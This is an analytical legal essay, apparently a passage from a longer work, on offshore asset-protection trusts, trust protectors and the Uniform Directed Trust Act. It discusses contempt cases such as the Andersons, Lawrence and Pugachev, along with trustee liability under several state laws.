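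Inability to obey a court order is a defense to civil contempt. The FTC had to prove only that the Andersons had violated a clear order, and nobody disputed that the money was still abroad. The couple then had to show "categorically and in detail" why they could not comply. The Ninth Circuit set an especially high standard of proof for offshore trusts, because planners had openly advised clients to "order" a trustee to return the money, knowing it would refuse.

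The Andersons relied on the fact that AsiaCiti had removed them as trustees, but they were still protectors and could appoint new trustees. More importantly, they could decide whether there was any duress, because the definition depended on the protector's opinion and the protector's written certificate on the question was conclusive. The appeals court reasoned that they could have certified to AsiaCiti that no event of duress had occurred. AsiaCiti would then have lost its ground for keeping the money.

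The Andersons' behavior supported this reading. The FTC, not the Andersons, told the judge that they were protectors, and they immediately tried to resign. They would have had little reason to resign so quickly if the position had no power. They had also previously obtained more than $1 million from the trust to pay their taxes.

The reasoning has a gap, because nobody tested whether AsiaCiti would have obeyed such a certificate. AsiaCiti could have argued that the clause covered only a certificate that duress *had* occurred. The judges did not need to resolve this, since the Andersons had the burden of proof and an appeals court overturns findings of fact only for clear error. They also left open whether people can use the defense if they deliberately made themselves unable to comply.

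The opinion shows planners how to limit what a court can achieve by ordering a protector to act. Planners can write the duress clause so that it also suspends the protector's own powers, or they can give the protector only vetoes. For example, a judge could order Ines to consent to a payment, but her consent would have no effect unless Calder had proposed one.

### What the FTC recovered

Jailing the Andersons did not bring the money back. Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis* reports that the FTC separately sued the Cook Islands trustee, which handed over $1.2 million in December 2002. A $26.6 million judgment against the couple still stands. Harris's *FTC v. Affordable Media* says the trust's assets were never recovered, but Alper Law's account is more specific. Both accounts come from asset-protection lawyers, who have a commercial reason to stress how little the government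 got.

If the figure is right, the FTC recovered less than a fifth of the estimated commissions and under 5% of the judgment. The trust may not have held much more by then, but the Andersons had given the court only limited information about what was in it.

### Six years in prison

The Andersons spent about six months in custody, while Stephan Jay Lawrence spent more than six years. Lawrence was a trader whose companies had lost about $20 million in the 1987 stock market crash. His broker, Bear Stearns, demanded the money, and the dispute went to arbitration. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Dangerous Intersection of Bankruptcy and Offshore Asset Protection*, Lawrence set up an offshore trust 66 days before the arbitrator ruled against him. He put in about $7 million, which a bankruptcy judge later described as 90% of his assets.

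As settlor, Lawrence had kept the power to appoint the trustees, which protectors usually hold, though he did not have that title. Later amendments suspended his powers whenever he was under duress and barred him from ever being a beneficiary. After he went bankrupt, a court ordered him to hand over the trust's assets to his creditors' representative. Lawrence signed a document appointing the representative as trustee. The existing trustees did not respond, and Lawrence said he could do no more.

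The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, rejected this in *In Re Stephan Jay Lawrence* (2002) because Lawrence could appoint trustees who would make him a beneficiary again and then pay him everything. The duress amendment was also void against his creditors under Florida law, because he had created the trust for his own benefit. The court then answered the question left open in the Andersons' case, holding that even if Lawrence really could not comply, he had no defense because he had caused the problem himself.

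A bankruptcy judge first jailed him in October 1999, but a higher court released him two days later because a bankruptcy judge lacked the power to imprison him. That court then upheld the contempt finding, and he surrendered on September 15, 2000. He stayed in prison until December 2006.

### When contempt stops being coercive

Lawrence got out of jail without handing over the money. Civil contempt is meant to make people obey, not to punish them, so imprisonment has to end once it has no realistic chance of working. The Eleventh Circuit told the bankruptcy court to reconsider his case at reasonable intervals, and to release him if it became convinced that he could pay but never would. According to *The United States Of Asset Protection*, the judge who released him concluded that Lawrence had come to value his money, "whatever may be left", more than his liberty.

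The rule therefore rewards debtors who hold out. If the whole $7 million survived, Lawrence kept a little over $1.1 million for each year he spent in prison. The rule also softens the court's harsh view of debtors who made it impossible for themselves to comply. A debtor who really cannot comply can still be in contempt, but jail cannot change that, so a court has no lawful reason to continue it for long.

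There is no fixed point at which jailing someone for contempt becomes punitive. Turley (2009), in *Pennsylvania Man Released After Record 14-Year Incarceration for Contempt*, describes a prisoner whose judge decided after fourteen years that the contempt order had become punitive. Turley asks why it had not become punitive after one year. One possible answer is that the length of a refusal is the main evidence of stubbornness, and a judge known to release people after a year would give every debtor a reason to hold out that long. But that argument sets no limit on confinement, and it hardly justifies fourteen years.

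Judges may also be unable to tell refusal from inability. According to FindLaw, the treasure hunter Tommy Thompson agreed in 2015 to surrender 500 gold coins, which he said were in a trust in Belize, but then said he could not remember where they were. The judge returned him to jail and fined him $1,000 a day until he revealed the location. If Thompson had really forgotten, neither jail nor fines could make him reveal it, but a judge who accepted forgetfulness too readily would encourage other debtors to claim it.

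### How a flight clause works

A flight clause moves a trust to another country or trustee when a threat appears. The Andersons' trust combined one with its duress clause. A trustee in the threatened territory lost title to the property, which automatically passed to a remaining trustee somewhere safe. The trust was then administered where that trustee was based. The transfer required no signature, so a judge could not stop it by forbidding someone to sign.

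Such a clause can protect a family from a government that confiscates private fortunes. It works equally well against a court trying to collect a fair debt, because a threat triggers the clause whether or not the threat is just.

A flight clause also needs another trustee who can take title. Once AsiaCiti had removed the Andersons, it seems to have been the only trustee left, so there was no obvious trustee to receive title when the FTC sued AsiaCiti in the Cook Islands. If Helen's trust had a flight clause, a trustee in the Pacific might become the owner of the boatyard, but the slipways and sheds would stay in place, and a local court could still seize them.

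### When the protector still owns the property

Creditors of Sergei Pugachev, a Russian banker, pursued assets he had put into trusts. His bank, Mezhprom, collapsed in 2010, and its liquidator said he owed more than $1 billion. Pugachev left Russia in January 2011. Over the next two years, he put about $95 million of assets into five New Zealand trusts. The assets included a £12 million London house and a Caribbean holiday home worth about $40 million.

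Contempt was of little use against Pugachev. He had been living in a French chateau, according to the High Court of Justice's *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank and Another v Sergei Viktorovich Pugachev and Others* (2017), and Mondaq's *Illusory trusts in the British Virgin Islands* notes that he had not served his prison sentence for contempt because he was beyond the court's reach. The creditors instead argued that the property had always remained his.

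Pugachev was settlor, protector and one of the beneficiaries. The trustees needed his consent to distribute property, change the beneficiaries or amend the terms, and he could dismiss them "with or without cause". Erskine Chambers' *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank v Pugachev & Ors* (2017) explains that he could block any payment to his family and replace the trustees until he found some who would pay him. Fiduciary duties would have prevented this, but the judge, Birss, read the trusts' terms as leaving Pugachev free to use his powers selfishly. He concluded that the trustees held everything for Pugachev alone, so his creditors could claim it.

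The Andersons' duress clause had merely failed to help them, but Pugachev's became further evidence that he had never given the property away. If a court compelled him to do something, he stopped being protector and his son Victor took over. HSF Kramer's *English High Court finds settlor retained beneficial ownership* (2017) quotes Birss calling the clause "an attempt to make the trust judgment proof". Birss doubted that a protector who had to act for all the beneficiaries would need it.

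Mondaq's *An offshore perspective on the true effect of Mr Pugachev's trusts* argues that this reasoning goes too far. If Pugachev had fallen out with his partner and ordered the trustee to give him the London house, the trustee could have refused, because Pugachev had not kept a power to revoke the trust or to appoint the property to himself. He could have dismissed the trustee, but an honest replacement would also have had to consider his partner and children. His veto might have been meant only to keep the house as the family's home.

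This is a serious objection to treating the powers as ownership, but it assumes that the replacement would be honest. Birss also found that Pugachev's lieutenants did whatever he told them, and that the New Zealand solicitor who drafted the trusts and ran the trustee companies had no intentions independent of Pugachev's. On those facts, Birss would have reached the same result even if the powers were fiduciary on paper, because he held that the documents would then be shams, meant to mislead outsiders about who controlled the property.

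HSF Kramer suggests that someone with powers as wide as those in this ruling would not be treated as the owner if the trust's terms barred that person from benefiting. Ines passes this test because she is not a beneficiary of Helen's trust. New Zealand's Supreme Court applied a similar distinction in December 2024 in *Cooper v Pinney*, a property dispute between former partners. King and Dean explain in *When are trustee rights considered relationship property?* that Mr. Pinney's powers over a family trust were not equivalent to ownership, because he could not use them in his own interests and could not control the trust alone, as it needed two trustees.

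### The planners' defense

Lawyers who design offshore trusts say the fault in these cases lies in bad drafting, not in offshore trusts themselves. They argue that a surgeon or builder who may one day face a ruinous lawsuit can lawfully set money aside before any claim exists, as some American states also allow. In their view, the wrong lies in hiding money from a creditor who is already pursuing it. Lawrence plainly did that, and the Solows seem to have done so too. According to a chronology in a court order published by the US securities regulator (SEC, 2010), Mrs. Solow hired a firm specializing in Cook Islands trusts four days after the jury's verdict in her husband's case.

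The Andersons fit the defense well. They created their trust in 1995, almost two years before they began working with Sterling, so the cheated investors were future creditors at the time. This made no difference to the contempt finding, because a judge who orders people to return money considers what they can do now, and even an honest motive in 1995 would not have reduced the powers the Andersons held in 1998.

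Planners therefore advise clients to give up those powers. Alper Law's *Lawrence v. Goldberg* blames Lawrence's long imprisonment on the control he kept, and says that no reported case has defeated a properly structured Cook Islands trust with an independent trustee. This claim is partly circular, because a planner can say that any trust that failed was improperly structured. Alper Law also cites the 2008 *Grant* case, which is better evidence. A federal court in Florida declined to hold a settlor in contempt because a Jersey trustee had genuinely refused to return the money and the settlor could not force it to.

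*Grant* suggests that a settlor who has really lost control of the money can avoid jail, even in a state where the *Lawrence* rule on self-inflicted impossibility applies. But that settlor may never get the money back, whether or not anyone sues. Many clients presumably want a trustee who will refuse their requests during a court case and grant them afterwards. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a rational person might send millions of dollars overseas and keep no control over the money, but it shared the trial judge's skepticism.

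Suppose Helen is still alive, has moved $2.4 million to a trustee in the Cook Islands for her own benefit, and has made Ines the protector. A creditor wins a judgment, and the judge orders Helen to bring the money back. Helen can truthfully say that only Ines may certify that there is no duress. The judge will probably want to know what happened each time Helen asked for money before the lawsuit. If Ines sometimes refused, Helen has evidence that she gave up control, but if Ines approved every request within a day, Helen will find it much harder to prove that she cannot get the money now.

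## Splitting a trustee's job by statute: the Uniform Directed Trust Act

In the earlier disputes, judges worked out a protector's duties by reading one family's trust document, usually after money had disappeared or relatives had fallen out. A legislature can settle many of these questions in advance. In July 2017 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, approved the Uniform Directed Trust Act. According to the commission's *Current Acts*, the act lets settlors structure a directed trust freely while preserving key safeguards for beneficiaries. Morley was the drafting committee's reporter and Sitkoff its chair, so their article both explains the act in detail and argues for it.

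### Which powers the act covers

Section 2 of the act defines a power of direction as any "power over a trust" that the terms give to someone who can use it without being a trustee. Morley and Sitkoff's examples include valuing an asset, choosing who holds the trust's investments, and starting a lawsuit. The terms may also let the holder of such a power, called a director, sign an investment contract without the trustee. A settlor or beneficiary can be a director.

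Under Section 6, a director's powers come from the trust's terms. South Dakota's ready-made sets of powers can give a director more power than the settlor intended. If a settlor there appoints an accountant only to value private shares, the accountant becomes an investment trust advisor, who can also order the trustee to sell them unless the terms provide otherwise. The uniform act adds only the further powers "appropriate" for using those the director already has. Tom could therefore hire a valuer, or sue Calder for ignoring his instructions. Courts have not always recognized a right to sue. Nenno describes a 2014 case, *Schwartz v. Wellin*, in which a federal judge held that a protector could not stop the trustees from terminating a huge South Dakota trust.

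### Powers the act leaves out

Such a broad definition could make people fiduciaries by accident, so section 5 lists exclusions. A settlor who can revoke a trust, and so take the property back at any time, does not become a fiduciary under the act by giving the trustee orders. Morley and Sitkoff point out that Delaware's statute, read literally, would make her one. A beneficiary also owes no duty under the act when using a power that affects only his own interest. For example, Daniel could give up his own claims against Calder. But if the terms let a majority of beneficiaries release Calder from everyone's claims, the majority would owe the others a trustee's duties. Another exclusion covers powers that have their intended tax effect only if the holder is not a fiduciary, such as a right to swap trust assets for others of equal value.

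The act also excludes powers of appointment, which let someone who owes no fiduciary duty choose who will receive trust property. A husband might let his widow decide in her will which of his descendants get the capital, and she may choose for any reason within the terms. Section 5(c) presumes that a power to choose recipients is a power of appointment unless the terms provide otherwise. If Helen simply let Ines decide which relatives receive the capital, she could accidentally leave Ines with no duty under the act. To impose one, Helen would have to write that Ines holds the power as a fiduciary.

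For protectors, the act's most important exclusion is the power to appoint or remove a trustee. The committee left it out because settlors commonly granted this power long before directed trusts became popular. As a result, Ines would owe a trustee's duties when she vetoes a payment or amends the terms, but the act would impose none when she dismisses Calder. Other American law adds few duties. Morley and Sitkoff cite the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law, for the rule that the holder of this power need only respect any limits in the trust's terms, which is much less than the Jersey court expected in *Jasmine Trustees*.

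The gap lets a protector get around the act. If Ines had an express power to order the $150,000 payment to Daniel, she would have to use it as carefully and loyally as a trustee, but the act does not apply to her if she gets the same payment by letting Calder fear dismissal. Helen can close the gap by stating that Ines holds the power of removal as a fiduciary.

### The director's duty

Under section 8, a trust director has the same duty and liability as a trustee "in a like position and under similar circumstances". Many older state statutes call the director a fiduciary without specifying which kind, even though fiduciaries such as agents, company directors and trustees have different duties. The uniform act avoids that uncertainty by applying the state's existing trustee law to directors. If the legislature later changes what trustees must tell beneficiaries, the change applies to directors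 too.

The duty covers failing to use a power as well as using it. Tom therefore cannot defend ignoring the boatyard for ten years by saying that he never gave a bad order. Helen could lighten his job by making a power arise only on request. For example, a director might have no duty to consider a payment until a beneficiary asks for one. Her terms can also excuse Tom's mistakes, but only as far as they could excuse a trustee's.

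Doctors are an exception. A physician who certifies that Helen has lost mental capacity is using a power of direction, but owes no duty under the act unless the trust's terms impose one, though the rules of medical ethics still apply. The drafters feared that doctors would otherwise refuse the job.

### The directed trustee's duty

Suppose Tom orders Calder to sell a tenth of the boatyard shares. Calder must first check that the order is within Tom's power. If Helen's terms require written instructions and Tom telephones, Calder must not sell. If the order is valid, section 9 requires Calder to take reasonable action to carry it out, which includes selling within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. Calder does not have to consider whether the sale is wise. It must refuse a valid order only if complying would be willful misconduct on its part, and it can ask a court for instructions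 if it has reasonable doubt about its duty.

The act's central choice is to give the person who makes a decision nearly all the responsibility for it and leave a small part with the trustee who carries it out. The committee considered giving the trustee no responsibility at all, as Alaska, Nevada, New Hampshire and South Dakota do. Supporters of that approach argue that Helen could have made Tom the sole trustee, so she should also be free to make him solely responsible for his decisions. The committee replied that Helen had instead kept a trustee at the centre of the arrangement, and that by tradition a trustee must always be answerable to the beneficiaries for something.

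The committee also doubted that judges would respect a complete exemption. In *Jo Ann Howard v. Cassity* (2017), which Morley and Sitkoff cite, a federal appeals court held that a trustee still had a duty to make sure the money was prudently invested, even though a statute seemed to free the trustee from all liability for an adviser's investment decisions. A low but explicit standard may therefore protect a trustee better than a complete exemption that a court might not honor.

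Section 9 also limits a director's power to release a trustee from liability. If Helen gave Ines that power, Ines could not use it to release Calder from liability for willful misconduct. A release for any other breach would fail if Calder had obtained it by improper conduct or Ines did not know the important facts.

### Co-trustees and the rules of office

A serving trustee cannot be a trust director under the act. If Helen made Tom a co-trustee with Calder, the law of co-trustees would apply by default, and Calder would have to guard against Tom's breaches even if the terms gave Tom the final say over the boatyard. Section 12 lets Helen reduce Calder's duty to that of a directed trustee. The drafters saw little point in forbidding this, because she could get the same result by making Tom a director. Tom would still owe a trustee's full duties.

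Trust documents often provide that one trustee's decision prevails in a disagreement and that the other trustee is not liable for it. Morley and Sitkoff read section 12 as leaving the other trustee under such a clause liable only for willful misconduct. The act applies to decisions made after it takes effect, even in existing trusts, so an old clause may now remove a safeguard that the settlor expected to keep.

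Section 16 applies the rules for trustees to a director's acceptance of office, bond, pay, resignation, removal and replacement, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. Courts will have to adapt these rules to directors. A trustee can accept the job by starting to manage the property, but a director whose only task is to judge Helen's mental capacity may do nothing for decades. A bond insures beneficiaries against a fiduciary's misuse of property, so it rarely makes sense for a director, who usually holds no property. Reasonable pay for a director who seldom acts may be zero.

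The rules on leaving office matter more to beneficiaries. Daniel or Clara could ask a court to remove Tom on the same grounds as a trustee, without first arguing about which test applies to a protector. If Tom died, a court would normally need to fill his post, since nobody else could direct Calder about the boatyard. A committee of five could usually carry on after losing two members. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) describes a new statutory section on filling vacant posts when the trust's terms offer no workable method.

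### An $18 million loss under four laws

Suppose Calder is also the trustee of a $40 million trust for a young woman named Nora, and $30 million of it is in shares of her family's packaging company. The terms let her uncle Martin, who runs the company, direct Calder to sell or keep the shares. Calder suggests selling some, but Martin directs Calder in writing to keep them all. The company then loses its largest customer, the shares fall by 60%, and the trust loses $18 million.

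Nora's lawyers will probably start with Martin. If he is a fiduciary, they must prove that he breached his duty and that the breach caused a loss. The fall in price alone does not prove this, particularly if the settlor wanted to keep the company in the family. They must also show what a careful trustee in his position would have done. If such a trustee would have sold $20 million of the shares before the fall, Martin's breach cost the trust about $12 million, before tax and any gain or loss on the reinvested money.

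The claim against Calder depends much more on which law governs the trust. The Uniform Trust Code, an earlier model law that many states have adopted, dealt with directions in section 808. Delaware's rule is in section 3313(b), and the Delaware code defines "wilful misconduct" separately.

| Governing law | What Nora must prove against Martin | What Nora must prove against Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Directed Trust Act | Breach of the duties of a trustee in his position | Willful misconduct in complying, which the act does not define |
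| Uniform Trust Code, section 808 | Breach of a fiduciary duty, which the code presumes he owes | That the order was manifestly contrary to the trust's terms, or that Calder knew it was a serious breach of Martin's duty |
| Delaware, section 3313(b) | Breach of fiduciary duty, unless the terms make him a non-fiduciary | Intentional wrongdoing that was malicious, or designed to defraud or to seek an unconscionable advantage |
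| Nevada, with terms that make Martin a non-fiduciary | No claim for breach of fiduciary duty | No claim for following the order, on the statute's wording |

If Calder merely thought that Martin was unwise, Nora would probably lose a claim against it under all four laws. But suppose Martin had emailed Calder that the shares should be sold, and that he was keeping them because a buyer would replace him as chief executive. Under section 808, that email would probably be enough for Nora to win, because it shows that Calder knew of a serious breach. She would not have to prove that Calder wanted to harm her.

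Under the uniform act, Nora could argue that Calder committed willful misconduct by knowingly following a disloyal order, but the act has no definition that settles the point. Delaware defines the term more narrowly and expressly excludes negligence, gross negligence and recklessness. If Calder had complied only to avoid a quarrel with Martin, Nora might well fail. She would have a stronger case if Calder had also helped Martin hide the company's losses from her.

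The result changes again when the terms free Martin from fiduciary duties. Delaware allows this, and in the 2017 *Mount* case its Court of Chancery dismissed a complaint against a protector who was not a fiduciary under the trust's terms. Nora could still sue Martin for fraud, but not for carelessness or for putting his job first. Morley and Sitkoff find it strange that the person who makes the decision can have lighter duties than the trustee who carries it out.

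Section 3313(b) protects a trustee who follows an adviser's direction, even if the adviser is not a fiduciary. It therefore does not support the view of Greenleaf Trust's panel that the duty then stays with the directed trustee. Greenleaf Trust instead concluded in a May 2026 post that apparently neither the trustee nor the adviser need owe fiduciary duties. That slightly overstates the section's effect, because Calder would remain liable for wilful misconduct.

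Nevada comes closer to leaving nobody responsible. As Nenno explains, its code treats investment advisers as fiduciaries unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, and sets no standard of liability for a trustee who obeys an adviser. Read literally, the statute would let both Martin and Calder escape responsibility for the $18 million. A court might reject this result, as the judges in *Cassity* did, but Nora would have to win that argument before recovering anything.

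### Whether total responsibility shrinks

Morley and Sitkoff claim that a willful misconduct rule increases the total duties owed to beneficiaries, compared with an ordinary trust. Martin owes the same duties in making his decisions as a sole trustee would, and Calder owes a smaller duty in addition. Their claim is right on paper, but how much this helps Nora depends on who would otherwise have made the decision.

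If the settlor would otherwise have made Martin the sole trustee, the act clearly leaves Nora better off, because she can sue Martin as before and also has a possible claim against Calder. But many settlors choose a directed trust instead of giving all the powers to a trust company. If Calder had been the sole trustee and had carelessly kept the shares, Nora could have recovered the $12 million from a company with capital and probably insurance. Under the act, she can win the same judgment against Martin, but if he owns $2 million, she will collect at most that much unless he is insured or she can prove willful misconduct by Calder.

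Martin and Calder together also have less responsibility than they would as ordinary co-trustees, who must each guard against the other's breaches. By default, the uniform act requires them to share relevant information but not to monitor each other.

Dividing the work can also leave part of it undone. A sole trustee must consider whether 75% of the trust should be in one company. Martin, whose expertise is in packaging, may consider only whether the company is sound, while Calder can diversify only the other $10 million. Section 8 should prevent Martin from ignoring the rest of the portfolio, since a trustee who controlled the shares would have to take it into account, but someone would have to argue this in court.

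Morley and Sitkoff's claim is therefore correct about legal duties but does not reliably predict how much a beneficiary can recover. A settlor could narrow the difference by requiring the director to carry insurance or having an independent person review the largest holding each year.

### The objection from Delaware

Nenno, whose employer acts as a directed trustee, calls the uniform act's approach unsatisfactory. He draws on Jane Ditelberg's article comparing the act with the Illinois and Delaware statutes. In her example, an adviser orders the trustee to sell an asset to the adviser's spouse. She argues that a Delaware trustee should carry out the sale, even if the price is bad for the trust, because any misconduct is the adviser's. The trustee would be liable only for its own willful misconduct in carrying out the order, such as deliberately selling the wrong asset. Under the uniform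 act, the trustee must refuse if complying would itself be willful misconduct, so it has to consider what the order would do.

The objection is partly about cost, since trust officers told Nenno that reviewing someone else's decisions is far harder than making their own. He was writing about section 808, and he quotes two Delaware lawyers who say it turns the trustee into a guarantor of the adviser's decisions. The lawyers' claim is exaggerated, because section 808 required actual knowledge of a serious breach, and a guarantor pays whether or not it knew. Still, a trustee that wants to avoid an argument about what it knew has a reason to investigate or to charge for the risk.

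Nenno also complains that the uniform act leaves "willful misconduct" undefined. A trustee's lawyers cannot be sure, for example, whether a court would count deliberately ignoring a warning. He would still keep some liability for the trustee, and he faults Alaska, Nevada and South Dakota for setting no standard, since courts will then have to create their own.

Morley and Sitkoff had addressed most of these points two years earlier. They argued that definitions of willful misconduct vary widely and that directors' powers vary even more, so judges should work out the meaning case by case. Delaware adopted the standard for directed trusts in 1994 but did not define it until 2010. In difficult cases, a trustee can ask a court for instructions. The drafters also stressed that a trustee need not judge whether an order is reasonable.

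The drafters have the better argument about the sale to the spouse. Delaware's exception is for wilful misconduct "on the part of the fiduciary so directed", and those words do not limit it to mistakes or sabotage in carrying out the order. If Calder knowingly sold a $1 million building to Martin's wife for $100,000, a Delaware court could decide that Calder had joined in a fraud. The two laws may differ less than Ditelberg suggests. The objection that the act does not define "wilful misconduct" is stronger, because a trustee has to set its fee before any court has explained the term. Going to court for instructions also costs money and may take longer than a buyer will wait. A state that shares this concern can add Delaware's definition and leave the rest of the act unchanged.

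Suppose Martin had ordered Calder to sell all the shares while they were worth $30 million, and Calder mislaid the order for three months, by which time they had fallen by 60%. Under the uniform act, Calder would be liable for failing to take reasonable action. Morley and Sitkoff note that Delaware's section 3313(b), read literally, might protect Calder because the delay was only negligent. A court could avoid that result by holding that a trustee who carries out an order three months late has not acted "in accordance with" it. But few settlors would want a trustee's liability for clerical errors to depend on a court accepting that argument.

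### How many states have enacted it

About 20 jurisdictions have enacted the act. O'Brien's *Law Firms as Trust Directors* reported 20 enactments, and a bill introduced in one more jurisdiction, based on the commission's October 2025 map. Nenno had listed 13 in September 2020, and McKay (2023), the chair of the District of Columbia's uniform law commission, counted 16. Vermont's governor approved a version in May 2024 (LegiScan, *An act relating to the Uniform Directed Trust Act*, 2024), and Oklahoma's took effect that November (Oklahoma Bar Association, *Oklahoma Enacts Seven Uniform Acts in 2024*). The D.C. Council's *Uniform Directed Trust Amendment Act of 2024* (2024) was due to take effect in March 2025.

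Greenleaf Trust's May 2026 post counts fewer states, 17, plus 19 with "some version" of the act. The two counts may differ because states alter the act when they adopt it, and it is unclear how many changes a state can make before its law no longer counts as the uniform act. Michigan, one of Greenleaf's 17, replaced the willful misconduct standard with one based on the trustee's own fraud or collusion, so Nora would have a harder case against Calder there than in a state that kept the original section 9.

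The commission deleted Section 808's rules on directed trusts from the Uniform Trust Code in 2018, and it instructs states in the uniform act's official text to do the same. In 2020, Nenno still found laws based on Section 808 in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Morley and Sitkoff report that no legislature that had drafted a law specifically for directed trusts chose the section's standard. Most of the states that kept it had adopted it along with the rest of the code, so some beneficiaries may have a stronger claim against a directed trustee because of a provision that legislators never examined closely.

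## Duties to monitor, warn and share information: Rollins and Duemler

A directed trustee is usually not liable for following a valid order, so beneficiaries who lose money may sue over what the trustee failed to tell them. A Virginia court in 2001 and a Delaware court in 2004 reached different results on such claims.

### Silence about a falling stock

In 1977 a Virginia family created two trusts for their children and grandchildren, funded mainly with shares in Tultex, a textile company. Under the trusts' terms, the living children or the beneficiaries decided which assets to keep, buy or sell. At the start, the trustee, Piedmont Trust Bank, got the beneficiaries' written permission to concentrate the trusts in Tultex and another company, Pannill Knitting. In 1997 it sold the Tultex shares on the beneficiaries' instructions, at a twentieth of their peak value. The beneficiaries sued Piedmont's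 successor, Branch Banking and Trust, claiming they had lost $25 million. They alleged that the trustee had discussed investments with the settlors but told the beneficiaries nothing.

In *Rollins v. Branch Banking Trust*, the trustee asked the court to dismiss most of the case, arguing that it would fail even if every alleged fact were true. Apgar (2001) dismissed the claim that the trustee should have diversified, because only the beneficiaries could make that decision. Under a Virginia statute, a trustee without authority over investments was liable, if at all, only as a "ministerial agent", someone who carries out orders without using judgment.

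But Apgar let the claim for breach of fiduciary duty continue. He reasoned that a trustee must keep itself informed about the trust and tell the beneficiaries whatever they need to know to protect their interests. The statute excused the trustee only for not doing things it had no power to do, and the trustee could have told the beneficiaries about Tultex. The trustee had not challenged another claim, that it was slow to sell after the beneficiaries ordered it to, so that claim also went ahead.

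Apgar never found that the trustee had breached its duty, because at that stage he had to assume that the allegations were true. Nenno reports that the parties then settled. Later accounts often overstate the result. Greenleaf Trust writes that the court found a breach, and the drafters' comments in the Maine Legislature's version of the uniform act say that the court held the trustee liable. A trial judge made the decision under a statute that Virginia has since revised, so it is more useful as an argument than as a precedent.

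### An adviser who missed an offer

The Delaware case concerned a trust whose investment adviser, R. Leigh Duemler, was a securities lawyer. The trust held securities that became subject to an exchange offer, an invitation to swap them for something else. Duemler did not direct the trustee, Wilmington Trust, to accept the offer, and he later sued the trustee for the resulting loss.

The Court of Chancery ruled for Wilmington Trust in November 2004. In the passage that Nenno quotes from the unpublished ruling, the court held that section 3313(b) of Delaware's code protected the trustee because Duemler had made the decision and Wilmington Trust had followed it without wilful misconduct. It also held that the trustee had no duty to give Duemler information or to find out whether he was fully informed.

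Wilmington Trust apparently did not send Duemler the exchange offer, though it may have sent him other information. According to a passage Nenno quotes, it did not commit wilful misconduct "by not forwarding the Exchange Offer materials". Yet Nenno, whose employer was the defendant, describes the case as one in which the trustee forwarded relevant information to a sophisticated adviser.

That makes the ruling more generous to trustees than Nenno's summary suggests. Companies normally send such offers to the registered owner, which in a directed trust is the trustee, so an adviser may never see one unless the trustee passes it on. It might have been reasonable to expect Duemler, a securities lawyer, to follow news about the trust's holdings. But the quoted reasoning does not depend on that expertise, so it would apply equally to Tom, whose expertise is in boats.

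### Plaintiffs who had made the decisions themselves

In both cases, the people suing had held the power to make the decision and complained that the trustee had not given them the information they needed to use it well. Neither court had to decide what a trustee should tell someone like Nora, whose uncle Martin controls the family's packaging shares. Apgar's reasoning would help her, because he based the duty to warn on a beneficiary's interest in the trust, not on any power over its investments. The Delaware court's reasoning probably would not help her, since it excused the trustee from informing even the person who had to decide.

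The difference is partly due to the statutes. Virginia's statute expressly left a trustee liable for failing to try to prevent a breach of trust, whereas Delaware's section 3313(b) made an exception only for wilful misconduct.

Several legislatures changed their statutes in response to *Rollins*. Under Delaware's rule, which Nenno quotes, a directed trustee need not monitor or consult the adviser, or warn beneficiaries that it would have decided differently, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. South Dakota has a similar rule and also requires anyone suing the trustee to prove the case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil plaintiffs usually face. Nenno cites a criticism that Alaska's statute covers directions a trustee has followed but not an adviser's failure to give any, so it would not have protected the trustee in *Rollins*.

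### Sections 10 and 11 of the uniform act

The Uniform Directed Trust Act separates sharing facts from giving warnings. Under section 10, a trustee and a director must give each other information that is reasonably related to the powers or duties of both. The drafters' comments, which the Maine Legislature printed with its bill, explain that a person cannot be expected to have information unrelated to their own job, and the recipient does not need information unrelated to theirs. The comments' examples include asset valuations, distributions, amendments and changes of investment strategy. The duty applies even if nobody asks, so if Ines amended Helen's trust, she would have to tell Calder.

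Each side may also rely on information the other provides. If Tom gives Calder a value for the boatyard and Calder uses it in the trust's accounts, Calder is not liable for a resulting breach unless using the figure would be willful misconduct.

Section 11 removes the duty that Apgar recognized. Unless the terms provide otherwise, Calder need not monitor Tom, or tell Tom or the beneficiaries that it might have acted differently. Speaking up once does not oblige it to do so again. The same rule frees directors from any duty to monitor the trustee, the issue that divided the judges in *McLean*.

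Calder must still send the beneficiaries its ordinary reports and answer their reasonable questions, as far as the state's general trust law requires. Tom has a trustee's duty of disclosure, so he would have to tell Daniel and Clara before directing an unusual transaction such as the sale of the yard.

In *Shelton v. Tamposi*, a New Hampshire case, the trustee decided on distributions while investment directors controlled the assets. She wanted them to sell some illiquid investments so that she could pay a beneficiary, but they refused, and in 2013 the state's supreme court sided with them. According to the drafters' comments, section 10 would have required the directors to explain how their investments affected the trust's cash, and the trustee to say how much cash she needed. Exchanging this information earlier might have prevented the shortage, but it would not have given the trustee the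 power to order a sale.

The comments say that the statutes on which section 11 is based were meant to reverse *Rollins*. But the beneficiaries in that case controlled the investments, so they would probably have counted as directors. Section 10 would then have required the trustee to give them relevant facts about Tultex, but not to share its opinion that they should sell.

The act would probably also have changed the result in *Duemler*, because an exchange offer is directly related to both the trustee's ownership of the securities and the adviser's decision. Delaware's code now requires trustees and advisers to share necessary information only "upon request". That rule would not have helped Duemler much, because he did not know about the offer and so could hardly have asked for information about it.

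### Whether trustees should have to warn

A trustee like Calder receives the statements and tax papers for the assets it holds, so it may notice a problem years before Daniel or Clara does, and sending a letter takes little effort. But if Calder learned that Martin, the director, was keeping the packaging shares to save his job, telling him would be pointless, and section 11 would let Calder say nothing to Nora. Calder could still be liable if going along with Martin amounted to willful misconduct, but Nora would first have to find out about it.

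The main objection to a duty to warn is that it makes the trustee liable for decisions it cannot make. In *Rollins*, the claims about failure to diversify and failure to warn arose from the same fall in Tultex shares, so a trustee that defeated the first claim could still have lost much of the $25 million on the second. To know when a warning was due, the trustee would also have had to study the investments itself, work the settlors had assigned to someone else. That would threaten the lower fees that Flubacher and Brown (2018), in *If You Can't Beat 'Em, Join 'Em*, associate with directed trusts.

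Suppose Calder charges Nora's trust $40,000 a year and estimates that a duty to warn would create a one-in-500 chance each year of having to pay for an $18 million loss. Calder would need another $36,000 a year to cover that risk, plus the cost of paying someone to study packaging companies.

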